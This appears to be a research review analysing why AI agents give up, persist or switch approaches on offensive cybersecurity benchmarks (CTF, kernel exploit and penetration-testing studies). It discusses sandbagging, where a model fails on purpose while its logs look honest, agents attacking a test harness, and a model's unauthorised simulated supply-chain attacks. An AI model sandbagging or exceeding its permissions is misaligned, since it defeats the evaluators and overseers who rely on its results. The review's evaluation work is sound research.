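None of KEX-bench's three labels covers refusal. A model that declined to write a kernel exploit would therefore appear as an early termination, and readers can't tell from the published counts how often that happened.

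On other cyber tasks, refusals can almost entirely determine a model's score. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) gave each model three attempts at 39 Cybench challenges, which come from four hacking competitions, and counted refusals as failures. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 runs before making a single tool call and scored zero. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 runs and solved the other 11, for a score of 9.4%. In the same harness, both models answered most questions correctly when investigating an attack from the defender's side, so they clearly had relevant skills.

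Kassianik and colleagues used a harness that automatically recorded a refusal when a message made no tool call and contained an apology, a statement of inability or a reference to policy, or when the provider's content filter returned a notice. The same rule could match a message from a model that tried and failed, such as "I'm sorry, I was unable to find the flag." This hardly affects the result for Fable 5, which stopped before trying anything. But all seven of GPT-5.5's failures count as refusals, and some of them may have been ordinary giving up. The harness also ended a run at the first match, so a model that might have continued after an apology could not.

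A provider's filter can also end a run that the agent is trying to continue. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) reports that a cyber-risk filter interrupted 18 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol. Twelve of them stopped after ten failed attempts to recover, and the log recorded them as errors. Researchers could count the same event as a refusal, an error or an early termination.

### The harness's share

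Running the same model in two harnesses helps separate the model's contribution from that of the software around it. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) tested three models in D-CIPHER and in EnIGMA, a harness that gives a single agent interactive debugging tools. Each attempt had a budget of about $3. Agents in EnIGMA exhausted the budget more often because they explored more, while those in D-CIPHER had more infrastructure and execution failures.

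Udeshi and colleagues' cost figures show a similar contrast. GPT-4o spent an average of $2.68 per challenge in EnIGMA and $0.96 in D-CIPHER, where it usually gave up. It solved about a tenth of the challenges in each. The EnIGMA figures came from earlier work, possibly with an older release of GPT-4o, so the harness may not explain the whole difference.

KEX-bench offers a closer match on Linux tasks without a PoC, where Sonnet 4.6 had the same prompt, tools and call limit in Claude Code and OpenCode. It stopped early in 6 of 18 failures in Claude Code and 13 of 21 in OpenCode. With so few failures, chance could explain the gap. OpenCode also didn't always make the model quit sooner. With a PoC, Sonnet 4.6 solved ten Linux tasks only in Claude Code, and on six of them the OpenCode run continued to the call limit.

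### Mistake, judgement or intent

Even on a CTF challenge, an agent that gives up may be right to do so, because a benchmark's copy of the challenge can be broken. Lee and colleagues found faulty setups or missing files in 21 NYU challenges and discarded those they could not repair. Udeshi and colleagues had used the same collection, so in some of the runs they counted as giving up, the agent may have been right to stop.

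Stopping can also be sensible when a solution exists but the agent is unlikely to find it. In Benkraouda and colleagues' runs, 70% of successes came within two minutes and 85% within five, so a run that had already lasted ten minutes was unlikely to succeed. Codex spent $0.86 per solved challenge, while every other model spent at least $2.11, probably in part because Codex quit early. When the researchers told it to persist, it solved only 10–15% of the challenges it had given up on. An agent that quits early might be the better choice for a user with many targets and a fixed budget.

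More detailed logs could narrow the possibilities. In *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve*, Hsu and Lu (2026) studied customer-service agents with a limit of 300 turns, twice the length of the longest run, so the limit never ended a run. A program sorted the runs in which the agent stopped without acting. Some agents had never asked for a fact they needed, some had asked but not received it, and others had every fact but did not use it. Hsu and Lu stress that these labels show where a run stopped, not why. KEX-bench's crash label gives similar information, since an agent that quits after a crash abandons more progress than one that quits before finding any way to reach the bug.

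Exit counts are least informative about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately fails at a task it could do. A sandbagging model could call the give-up tool, waste its budget or submit a wrong flag, and the log would look like that of an honest failure. Codex's pattern of competent work followed by an early stop is equally consistent with sandbagging and with an inability to combine the pieces. To tell them apart, researchers would have to change something that affects only the model's motive, such as whether the prompt describes the task as a test of dangerous abilities, and see whether the model still stops at the same point.

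## Does more budget, persistence or a second attempt help?

A count of exit reasons doesn't show whether an agent would have succeeded by continuing. To find out, researchers rerun failed tasks with a larger budget, an instruction to persist, or feedback on the first attempt. Agents told to persist have solved few of the tasks they had failed. Agents have solved many more after researchers removed a spending limit, mostly tasks where the limit had probably cut the first run short. Some of these successes may not be due to the change, because an agent that fails a task once often solves it on a second attempt with the same setup.

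### Rescue rates

Benkraouda and colleagues matched each change to the way a model usually failed. Codex tended to give up, so they told it to persist, and in a second version they also ruled out giving up. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5 tended to run out of money, so they raised the budget from $3 to $5 per challenge. They also raised the planner's limit from 30 rounds to 50 for the GPT-5 runs that had reached it. They calculated the rescue rate, the share of previously failed runs that succeed after one setting is changed. The counts in the table are calculated from their published rates.

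| Model | Change | Failed runs | Rescued | Rescue rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Told to persist | 47 | 7 | 15% |
| Codex | Told to persist, giving up ruled out | 41 | 4 | 10% |
| Opus 4.7 | $5 instead of $3 | 28 | 4 | 14% |
| GPT-5 | $5 instead of $3 | 29 | 3 | 10% |
| GPT-5 | 50 rounds instead of 30 | 9 | 1 | 11% |

Most of the other runs failed when they hit the next limit. Codex no longer gave up but reached the round limit, while GPT-5 used its extra rounds and then ran out of money. Benkraouda and colleagues conclude that the agents had hit a "competence wall", so extra resources could do little for them.

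Codex still failed in 40 of 47 cases when told to continue, which is fairly good evidence that quitting was not its main obstacle. But the seven extra solves are not trivial. If Codex also still solved the challenges it had solved before, its solve rate would rise from 45% with the default prompt to about 53%.

The samples are small, so the true rescue rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 28% for the 47 runs and from 2% to 44% for the nine runs. The budget increase was also modest, so the results can't rule out larger gains from $20 or $50.

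Benkraouda and colleagues also varied how much reasoning the models did. On a subset of the harder NYU challenges, the highest reasoning setting raised Codex's solve rate from 24% to 35% and GPT-5's from 36% to 44%, but lowered Opus 4.7's from 48% to 45%. For Codex, more reasoning seems to have helped at least as much as more persistence.

### The missing control

Codex solved seven challenges when told to persist. An agent that had failed 47 challenges, but had a 15% chance of solving each on any given run, would also solve about seven on average if it tried again with nothing changed.

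Benkraouda and colleagues ran each setting once per challenge and report no rerun with unchanged settings for comparison, so the instruction to persist may have contributed nothing. The missing comparison also weakens their conclusion about competence, because an agent that solves a task on an unchanged second attempt was able to solve it all along. They also reran only failures, so the rescue rates include solves that a new setting gained but not any it would have lost.

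Their other results suggest that outcomes do vary. Four of the models attempted the challenges with four different prompts. Of the challenges that a model solved with at least one prompt, it solved 72% with all four. For the other 28%, success depended on either the prompt or chance.

*Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* ran GPT-5.4 in the Codex harness five more times on every task, each time from a clean environment and with a reference proof of concept. These repeated runs can be used to estimate the role of luck.

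| | Linux (25 tasks) | Windows (20 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Solved in each run | 10, 10, 8, 10, 13 | 5, 6, 5, 3, 5 |
| Mean solve rate | 40.8% | 24.0% |
| Solved at least once | 21 | 7 |
| Expected if luck alone decided | 23 | 15 |

The last row assumes that all tasks on a platform are equally hard and that the runs are independent. If an agent solves a task with probability p, it fails five times in a row with probability (1 − p)⁵, so the expected number of tasks solved at least once is:

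number of tasks × (1 − (1 − p)⁵)

This gives 25 × (1 − 0.592⁵), or about 23 tasks, for Linux and 20 × (1 − 0.76⁵), or about 15, for Windows. At the opposite extreme, if the agent always solved some tasks and never solved the others, all five runs would solve the same tasks, about ten on Linux and five on Windows.

The Linux result is close to what luck alone would produce. GPT-5.4 failed most of the tasks in a typical run but solved all except four in at least one, so a single failure is weak evidence that it can't do a task. On Windows, five runs together solved only one more task than the best single run. The agent never solved the other 13 tasks, whereas luck alone would have left about five unsolved. Most of those 13 were probably too hard for it within the limits, although five attempts can't prove that any particular task was impossible. An agent with a 5% chance of solving a task would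 fail all five attempts 77% of the time.

The contrast does not show that Windows itself makes outcomes more fixed, because the prompts and tasks also differed. The Linux runs used the original prompt, while the Windows runs used a revised one with added operating instructions, and the two sets of tasks required different kinds of result. The prompt stayed the same within each platform, so the comparison with luck still holds.

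These counts also put bounds on how often a plain rerun solves a task that the first run failed, even though they don't show which tasks each run solved. Averaged over all pairs of runs, the second run must have solved between 20% and 43% of such tasks on Linux and between 6% and 12% on Windows. An unchanged second attempt on Linux therefore solved a larger share of failed tasks than any of the changes that Benkraouda and colleagues tried. The model and tasks were different, so the figure can't be subtracted from theirs, but luck can clearly turn 10–15% of failures into successes.

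Other security tests may be just as variable. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a study of attacks on simulated company networks, also found that results differed widely from run to run.

The kernel researchers separately chose five Windows tasks that GPT-5.4 had worked hard on and failed, and raised the limit from 300 tool calls to 600. They also told the agent to persist and set the harness to continue the run automatically. The agent solved one of the five, on call 317, after 12 earlier submissions to the verifier.

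That run did need the higher limit, since the usual one would have ended it 17 calls earlier. But at the Windows rerun rates above, rerunning five failed tasks with no changes would produce at least one success between a quarter and a half of the time. In the four failed runs, the agent made little use of the verifier after call 300. It submitted nothing more in two runs, once in another and five times in the fourth. The researchers acknowledge that they changed three things together, so the test can't isolate the effect of the budget.

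### Removing the spending limit

Shi and colleagues found a much larger effect when they removed the $10 limit from CyberGym-E2E. Opus 4.6's end-to-end solve rate on the 920 tasks rose from 37.9% to 62.6%. This comparison is more reliable than a rescue rate because it covers every task, including those the agent had already solved. Luck would make the agent lose about as many solves as it gained, so it is unlikely to explain a rise of nearly 25 percentage points.

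The extra money mostly helped the agent find vulnerabilities. When the agent received the crashing input and only had to repair the bug, removing the limit raised its solve rate just from 84.1% to 85.8%.

Results for older models on the first 615 tasks show that money helps some agents far more than others:

| Model | $1 limit | $5 limit | $10 limit | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.4% | 11.0% | 19.2% | 34.1% |
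| Sonnet 4.5 | 2.0% | 10.4% | 10.6% | not tested |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 4.4% | 14.5% | 20.7% | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.7% | 17.4% | 22.6% | not tested |

Opus 4.5 costs more per token, and the $10 limit cut off more than half of its runs. Many of these agents were still working, so the gain from removing the limit is weak evidence of what an agent loses by quitting. Sonnet 4.5 gained almost nothing from the second $5. Shi and colleagues don't report whether it spent the money without making progress or stopped before reaching the limit, in which case a larger budget couldn't help.

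These results don't necessarily conflict with the low rescue rates for reverse engineering. Raising the budget from $3 to $5 less than doubles it, whereas removing the limit lets a run cost several times as much. The tasks also differ. Agents usually solved the reverse-engineering challenges within minutes or not at all, while a longer search helps when looking for an unknown bug in a large code base.

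### Tens of millions of tokens

*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports tests with much larger budgets. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per run, and the security company Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns. The larger budgets helped older models too, but models released since November 2025 gained more and made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. AISI's agents solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

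Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Based on that pattern, a small increase should turn few failures into successes, even if a much larger one would turn many. A run with AISI's 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) analysed AISI's results for ten models on 71 CTF challenges, with five runs per challenge. All ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, by a lenient test that required a gain of only one percentage point per tenfold increase in budget. The analysis compared earlier and later points in the same runs, so every additional solve came from an agent that had continued working, not from a fresh attempt.

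Besides providing a budget, AISI's harness replaced old parts of the transcript with summaries, so that long runs would not overflow the context window, and gave the agent feedback on whether it had solved the task. The cyber runs also closely resembled the protocol that McFadyen and colleagues used for their other benchmarks, in which an agent could not simply declare itself finished. An agent with the same budget and an easy way to quit might solve fewer tasks.

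The benefit is clearest on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Across two simulated networks, AISI found gains of up to 59% when it raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, and Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at the upper limit.

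AISI has often used a limit of 2.5 million tokens on shorter tasks, the same limit as in the transcripts its researchers read for signs of giving up. AISI says this artificially lowers success rates, but it keeps the limit because the newest models otherwise solve too many tasks for AISI to estimate how long a task they can handle. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of cyber task that one recent model could complete 80% of the time from about 40 minutes of human work to about four hours.

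A larger budget eventually becomes poor value. Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This cost is high at very low budgets because almost no attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra spending goes to runs that have already made a fatal mistake or are following a useless lead.

### Starting again

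A second attempt can also use information about why the first failed. Shi and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 one more run at each task they had failed. Each run started in a new context window with a summary of the failed run, an analysis of the files it had produced and an explanation of why the verifier had rejected them. Opus 4.5's overall solve rate rose from 34.1% to 41.2%, and Sonnet 4.5's rose from 10.6% to 15.4%. The second run therefore solved about 11% of the tasks Opus 4.5 had failed and about 5% of those Sonnet 4.5 had failed. These rescue rates are no better than those for reverse engineering.

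Shi and colleagues attribute the gains to the feedback, because tasks that failed once "overwhelmingly" failed again without it. But they give no figure for the retries without feedback, and "overwhelmingly" would also describe the retries with it, where 89% of Opus 4.5's failed tasks and 95% of Sonnet 4.5's failed again. The feedback may well have helped, but readers can't tell how much without the missing figure.

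These studies also don't show whether the same money is better spent on one long run or several short ones. One run of 50 million tokens costs roughly as much as twenty of 2.5 million, and the twenty might solve more when luck matters as much as it did on the Linux kernel tasks. McFadyen and colleagues made this comparison only outside security. Of their benchmarks, the closest to security work is TerminalBench, a set of practical command-line tasks. With a total of 10 million tokens, models solved 65.7% of the tasks in one long run and 72.0% at least once across ten short runs. The short runs did better only once the total reached somewhere between 5 million and 10 million tokens, so each attempt needed enough budget to make progress. Opus 4.6 did better with one long run.

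*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) reports a similar pattern across four general benchmarks. Agents kept improving up to 100 million tokens, but past a certain point a fresh session added more than continuing the old one. The best remedy for a stuck agent may be to start a new session. This works best when a verifier can pick out the successful attempt. Without one, a user who gets conflicting security reports has to work out which is right.

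### When an agent may not stop

An agent that has run out of ideas and is not allowed to quit might still find the answer with its remaining budget, but it might also repeat itself, submit guesses or attack something outside the task.

McFadyen and colleagues found that agents on their non-security benchmarks often ran out of new answers while they still had submissions left. Each run allowed up to 999 submissions but ended when an LLM judge found three equivalent answers in a row. Even when the harness told the agent that its answers were wrong, this rule ended 61% of unsolved runs on TerminalBench and 99% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software-repair tasks.

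The researchers also removed multiple-choice questions from one benchmark, because an agent with unlimited submissions could guess the answer by trying every option. Flags are usually too long to guess this way, so wrong guesses at them seldom inflate a score, though they can still mislead a user who has no verifier.

Continuing can also lead an agent to abandon a correct answer. In runs where the agent received no feedback, McFadyen and colleagues found lower solve rates on most benchmarks when they scored only the first or last submission instead of the best one. The drop was largest on medical questions, where models reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A CTF harness prevents this if it ends the run when the agent submits the correct flag, but in a real penetration test the agent could discard a genuine finding.

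Some evidence suggests that agents leave the bounds of a task when they are stuck. Koyalwar partly blamed the rule against giving up for the attacks on the test harness in his audit. This is plausible, but it is one reader's interpretation, and there was no matched set of runs in which the agents were free to quit.

In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that the target relies on. The finding shows that a capable agent may exceed its permissions, but the comparison is between models, so it can't show whether telling an agent to persist makes these attacks more likely.

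The Codex experiment came closer to testing such an instruction. An instruction that ruled out giving up rescued 4 of 41 runs, while the milder instruction to persist rescued 7 of 47. Chance could easily explain the difference. Benkraouda and colleagues report which limits ended the remaining runs, but not how many wrong flags the agent submitted or whether it strayed from the target.

A fair test would run the same tasks with and without the ban on stopping, several times each, and count wrong submissions and out-of-bounds actions as well as solves. It should also include some unsolvable challenges. On those, the agent should stop and say the challenge can't be solved, and any flag it submits is a guess.

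## Changing approach too soon, or too late

An agent can abandon an approach while continuing the task. One of Koyalwar's agents kept naming the right technique and then doing something else. In tests by Bouchari and colleagues, the simplest agent dropped leads that were working to run irrelevant checks. *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (2025) reports that Claude Code and other agents lacked a consistent strategy, even in basic tasks such as scanning for open ports. These cases support the common claim that language models switch approaches too quickly. Security studies describe agents staying with an approach that isn't working at least as often, and some agents make both mistakes in the same run.

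### Underthinking in maths and science

The claim that agents change approach too soon comes largely from research on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) called it "underthinking" when a model drops a promising line of thought before working it through. They split each response into separate thoughts at the points where the model changed strategy, often with a word such as "alternatively". On average, wrong answers contained 418% more switches than right ones.

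This doesn't show that switching causes wrong answers, because models also switched more on harder problems, and it makes sense to keep trying new ideas on a problem the model doesn't understand. To separate the two explanations, Wang and colleagues gave two other models each thought along with the correct answer, and asked whether the thought could lead to that answer. Over 70% of wrong responses contained at least one thought that passed this test.

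That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test wrongly passed about 18% of incorrect thoughts when the researchers validated it. If a response contains six incorrect thoughts and the test's errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.82⁶, or about 70%. QwQ-32B-Preview, one of the models in the study, averaged 13 to 21 switching words per response, so many responses probably had more than six thoughts.

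Better evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers cut the odds of a switching word about twentyfold for the first 600 tokens of each thought. On AIME 2024, a maths competition, QwQ's accuracy rose from 38.3% to 44.1%, while the stronger DeepSeek-R1 improved only from 73.8% to 74.8%. Hasty switching had therefore caused some wrong answers, though few in the stronger model. Telling DeepSeek-R1 to complete every idea didn't help. Its accuracy with that instruction was 72.4%.

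*SmartSwitch* (2025) also found more underthinking on harder maths problems and in wrong answers, but stresses that switching is not a fault in itself. This matters even more in security work, because an agent can run a command and learn that an idea has failed, so it will often have a good reason to switch. Nobody seems to have tried the switching penalty on security tasks.

### Turning a transcript into a sequence

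Researchers who want to test the claim on security agents need a way to count switches. Benkraouda and colleagues wrote rules that assign every action in their reverse-engineering runs to one of six types:

- Triage: identifying the file and looking for readable text in it.
- Static analysis: reading the program's code without running it.
- Dynamic analysis: running the program, often in a debugger.
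- Scripting: writing or running a solver, a program that works out the answer.
- Validation: submitting a flag.
- Other: everything else, such as moving between folders.

The rules match patterns in the command itself. If one command line does several things, the first matching rule determines the command's type. The researchers then count transitions, which are pairs of consecutive actions. They count only pairs within one model's session, because D-CIPHER divides the work among several models.

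Here are two invented runs of seven actions each:

| | Solved run | Failed run |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | triage, static, static, script, dynamic, script, validate | triage, static, static, triage, static, static, static |
| Transitions that change type | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Transitions from static analysis to scripting | 1 of 2 | 0 of 4 |
| Transitions from static analysis to more static analysis | 1 of 2 | 3 of 4 |

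The pivot rate is the share of transitions that change type. It is 83% for the solved run and 50% for the failed one. The last two rows count only transitions that start from static analysis.

Benkraouda and colleagues compared solved and failed runs with an effect size called Cliff's delta. To calculate it for a behaviour such as the pivot rate, take every possible pair of one solved run and one failed run:

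δ = (share of pairs in which the solved run scores higher) − (share in which the failed run scores higher)

A delta of +1 means every solved run scores higher than every failed run, and 0 means neither group tends to score higher. If there are no ties, a delta of +0.38 means the solved run scores higher than the failed run in 69% of pairs.

### What separates solved runs from failed ones

The comparison covers the harder NYU challenges because most picoCTF runs were too short to profile. The ranges below span different groups of models and prompts. A positive value means the behaviour was more common in solved runs.

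| Behaviour | Cliff's delta |
|---|---|
| Moving from static analysis to scripting | +0.22 to +0.38 |
| Time spent scripting | +0.09 to +0.34 |
| Pivot rate | +0.04 to +0.23 |
| Time spent on dynamic analysis | −0.16 to −0.30 |
| Analysing the whole program again | −0.21 to −0.26 |
| Repeating earlier commands | −0.36 to −0.48 |

Failed runs had a slightly lower pivot rate than successful ones, which suggests that switching too often was not the main reason agents failed. Repetition was the clearest sign of failure. In about 74% of pairs of one failed and one successful run, the failed run repeated a larger share of its commands (delta of −0.48). Failed runs typically went from static analysis back to triage, or did several rounds of static analysis in a row.

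However, the pivot rate measures how often an agent switches activities, not how often it changes theories. An agent that writes five scripts in a row to test five different theories has a pivot rate of zero, while one that reads the code, writes a script and runs the program to test a single theory has a high rate. The profile therefore can't rule out that agents drop good theories too soon.

Run length may also explain part of the repetition. The median failed run on these challenges lasted 12.2 minutes, compared with 1.9 minutes for the median solved run. Later commands in a long run have more earlier commands they could repeat, so the share of repeats would tend to rise with length even if the agent's habits stayed the same.

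Agents usually get the flag by writing a solver, so the move to scripting is partly just a step in solving the task. They can rarely write a solver before they understand the program. Agents recognised the program's core algorithm in 76% of solved runs and 46% of unsolved ones. Not understanding the program could easily cause both the re-reading and the missing solver.

GPT-5 re-analysed the program about 9.6 times per run, and Opus 4.7 about 1.4 times. Codex did so only 2.2 times but solved the fewest challenges, so an agent can fail often without much repeated analysis.

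Two of the prompting strategies, ReAct and Reflexion, come closest to testing the effect of repetition. ReAct tells the model to write down a thought before each action, and Reflexion adds written self-criticism after a failed attempt. With either one, agents re-analysed the program about once per run instead of three times, and all four models solved between 2 and 12 percentage points more of the NYU challenges. But the prompts also changed other habits, including how often agents submitted a flag. Codex also gained slightly more from ReAct than GPT-5 did, even though GPT-5 repeated its analysis far more, so less repetition is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

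### Staying with the wrong plan

People who classify failures by hand can notice changes of idea that a command-matching rule misses. Deng and colleagues read 200 failed penetration tests. In 16% of them, the agent committed to one path too early, and in 12% it kept gathering information and never attacked. With a sample of this size, the second problem could be the more common one.

Changing approach too soon and changing it too late are both planning failures. These were a minority of failures on web challenges of one to three steps, but they dominated on the simulated company network, where an attack took five to ten steps. Deng and colleagues don't break down the two problems by task length, so it isn't clear which one grows faster as tasks get longer.

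They also built a new agent, PentestGPT v2, that estimates how hard each path is and leaves those that look hopeless. They compared it with the original PentestGPT on 13 practice machines:

| | PentestGPT | PentestGPT v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Paths explored per machine | 3.2 | 7.8 |
| Steps along a path before changing | 12.4 | 5.1 |
| Successful changes of path per machine | 0.4 | 2.6 |

On one machine, the original agent obtained scrambled passwords and tried 47 times to crack them. It never considered another way past the login page. The new agent also tried cracking them first, but after repeated failures it looked for alternatives and found one.

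With its best models, the new agent took control of 12 machines, while the original took control of at most 8. Better tools and a separate memory account for some of that gain. When the researchers added only the planning component to an agent that already had the tools, the number of machines rose from 9 to 11. That component also keeps a structured record of possible attacks, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of switching sooner. Still, it makes it unlikely that these agents mainly needed to stay longer on each path.

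Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues (2026) found even more persistence in their study of reverse engineering, *Towards LLM-Resistant Software Protection*. They tested Claude Code, Codex and ChatGPT-5.2 Pro on 24 challenges from 2025 competitions. They ran Claude Code and Codex both with and without a decompiler, a tool that turns a compiled program back into something like source code. Of the 120 combinations of challenge and set-up, 41 failed in all three attempts.

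Two people independently labelled the reasons for failure and settled their differences by discussion. The counts below are totals of their published labels, and a failure could have more than one label.

| Weakness | Meaning | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Plan persistence | Staying with a poor plan after repeated setbacks | 26 of 41 |
| Context limitation | Losing track of earlier evidence in a long run | 16 of 41 |
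| Over-trust in observations | Treating tool output or an untested theory as fact | 13 of 41 |
| Training bias | Forcing an unfamiliar program into a familiar pattern | 7 of 41 |

Eight of the 13 cases of over-trust also involved plan persistence. A false belief can make a bad plan look sound, so the agent has no reason to abandon it. In one challenge, the decompiler's output suggested that the program used a certain function to check its input. The function was a decoy that never ran, but several agents analysed it and derived a wrong solution. On challenges with such planted clues, agents tended to explain away evidence that contradicted their first impression.

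These labels probably overstate how harmful persistence is, because the readers labelled only failures. On one challenge, all four set-ups of Claude Code and Codex failed and were given that label, but ChatGPT-5.2 Pro found the answer after 253 minutes. The researchers also have no category for switching too soon, so their counts can't show how often this happened.

In *AEGIS*, Tung, Shi and colleagues (2026) saw one agent make both mistakes, abandoning some approaches too soon and staying with others too long. They tested two agents three times each on a 46-machine network built for a military cyber exercise. One agent, Cochise, dismissed possible attacks without trying them because a version number didn't match. Yet in all three runs it also kept working on minor weaknesses in a single web server and neglected other machines. The other agent, OpenHands, broke into a machine but kept losing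 its connection. Each time, it repeated the same break-in instead of making the connection more stable, which the researchers say a skilled tester would have done first.

Tung and colleagues based the comparison on their own experience of how experts work, and no expert attempted the same task. They also don't show that any of the dismissed attacks would have worked. But it's hard to describe the agent in the Cochise runs as simply too hasty or too stubborn, because it gave up too easily on ideas it hadn't tested and held on too long to ones that were producing little.

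### Many techniques, few flags

*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) provides the best-known evidence for thrashing, or jumping between techniques without progress, although it mainly traces where flags came from. The study labelled the technique used at every step by six models on four collections of CTF challenges. The figures are medians across the models.

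| Collection | Techniques per run | Runs that recovered a flag |
|---|---|---|
| InterCode | 2.5 | 79% |
| Hack The Box | 5.5 | 87% |
| CTFTiny | 6.5 | 86% |
| Cybench | 9.0 | 36% |

Cybench runs used the most techniques and recovered the fewest flags, which Milner and colleagues describe as "thrashing, not skill". But the collections differ in difficulty, which alone could produce this pattern.

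Even an agent that never switches techniques too soon could get results much like those on Cybench if the tasks were hard. Suppose it gives each technique a fair trial and stops when one works or when it has tried ten. On an easy collection of tasks, where each technique has a 50% chance of working, it tries two techniques on average and solves nearly every task. On a hard collection, where each has a 5% chance, it tries about eight on average and solves 40% of the tasks.

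Even across the four collections, using more techniques isn't consistently associated with failure. CTFTiny runs used more than twice as many techniques as InterCode runs and recovered slightly more flags. Runs that captured a flag through a demonstrated attack also used more techniques on average (5.2) than runs that got one through a shortcut (4.3).

An agent may switch approaches because it doesn't know what to do. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes small models that tried one strategy after another on CTF tasks until they ran out of turns. It attributes this to weak reasoning or missing knowledge, which forcing a model to stay with one strategy would not fix. Other evidence suggests that agents vary their approach too little. *CyBiasBench* (2026), cited by Milner and colleagues, recorded 630 sessions and found that each agent concentrated on a few of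 ten attack families, regardless of its prompt.

A better test would compare runs of the same model on the same challenge. It would count the techniques tried in the same number of early actions from each run, since longer runs leave more time to try them. To show that switching causes failure, researchers would also need to change how readily the agent switches, as Wang and colleagues did for maths.

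### What a good stopping rule would need to know

An agent should leave an approach when its remaining budget would probably achieve more elsewhere. To judge that, it needs to estimate how close the current approach is to working and how good the alternatives are. PentestGPT v2 makes the first estimate with a difficulty score:

difficulty = 0.3 × steps remaining + 0.3 × (1 − strength of evidence) + 0.2 × share of context window used + 0.2 × (1 − success rate so far)

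All four signals run from 0 to 1. The agent drops a path if its score stays above 0.8 after three attempts, though it can return to it if it later finds a password or other credential that might help. In a pilot study, the model's estimates of the remaining work were off by 4.2 steps on average, but it ranked the paths fairly well. The formula therefore uses the estimate only to compare paths.

The rule failed on the one machine that PentestGPT v2 couldn't break into. The attack depended on a custom communication protocol with no public documentation. The agent identified the right service, failed three times to find a flaw in it, and gave up on it. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their score can't distinguish a hard but manageable problem from one that requires a new idea.

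A success rate also treats all failed attempts alike. A good rule would give much more weight to a clean test that contradicts the theory than to a command that fails because of a typing error, since a typing error is almost no evidence about whether the approach is sound.

*Failure as a Process*, a study of 1,794 runs on general command-line tasks, found that error messages and similar signals were about as common in failed runs as in successful ones. But agents responded to at least one such signal in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs. In 24% of failures, the agent detected that something was wrong but spent most of its remaining steps fixing the wrong problem.

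The number of steps spent on a repair is a cruder guide. Successful recoveries in that study took a median of five steps, while failed attempts took a median of twelve. An agent that has spent ten steps on a repair therefore has reason to question its diagnosis, but a strict limit of five steps would cut off up to half of the recoveries that worked.

Hopeless runs are also hard to recognise while they are still in progress. The researchers gave a separate model, the monitor, the beginning of each run and asked whether the agent had passed the point after which it never recovered. The monitor caught 18% of the runs that had passed that point when it was given only the task's name, and 29% when it was also given the task's main requirements. A stopping rule therefore needs a clear statement of the goal, and will still miss most of these cases.

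Training could in principle teach a model when to stick with an approach. *SteadyThought* (2026) treats underthinking as a choice between completing a promising thought and switching to another, and prefers completion when the thought can lead to the correct answer. Researchers can apply that standard to problems whose answers they know, but an agent in the middle of an attack doesn't know the answer, so it has to test the target. If a single permitted command could show whether an idea works, as with the attacks that Cochise dismissed over a version number, its result is a better basis for deciding whether to continue than any estimate.

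## Tracing where an answer came from

An agent that has run out of approaches can still guess, and its chance of success depends on how many answers are possible. A flag that ends in eight random hexadecimal characters (0 to 9 and a to f) has 16⁸ possible values, or about 4.3 billion. An agent that submitted a thousand guesses on every such challenge would, on average, guess correctly once in about 4.3 million challenges.

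Some questions have much shorter answers, such as which of ten machines an intruder reached first. With ten equally plausible answers and three tries, blind guessing succeeds 30% of the time. An agent that can answer 40% of such questions without guessing, and guesses at the rest, would score 40% + 0.3 × 60%, or 58%. Guessing at short answers can therefore inflate the score without leaving an obvious sign, unlike guessing at flags, which mostly produces wrong submissions.

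Many flags fall between these extremes because their designers use readable phrases with digits in place of some letters. An agent that has recovered most of such a phrase can often guess the rest. Even when the characters are random hexadecimal digits, an agent missing only two of them has 256 candidates left.

### Counting wrong flags

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) wrote rules that sort failed CTF runs by cause. They tested Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight model from 2024, after removing the harness's tool for giving up, and limited each run to 20 rounds. The rules label a failure "wrong flag" if the agent was issuing flag-related commands when it failed. The table gives the average number of failures of each kind per pass through each collection.

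| Cause of failure | Cybench | NYU | InterCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window full | 2.4 | 8.3 | 3.7 |
| Output in the wrong format | 11.2 | 40.7 | 2.9 |
| Same output repeated to the end | 4.8 | 33.2 | 0.9 |
| Wrong flag | 0.9 | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| Out of rounds for another reason | 17.8 | 107.0 | 7.3 |
| Other | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| All failures | 37.4 | 193.5 | 16.2 |

Wrong flags make up about 2% of the failures on Cybench and NYU, and 8% on InterCode, which consists of the easier picoCTF challenges. Raising the limit to 30 rounds didn't increase wrong flags on any of the three.

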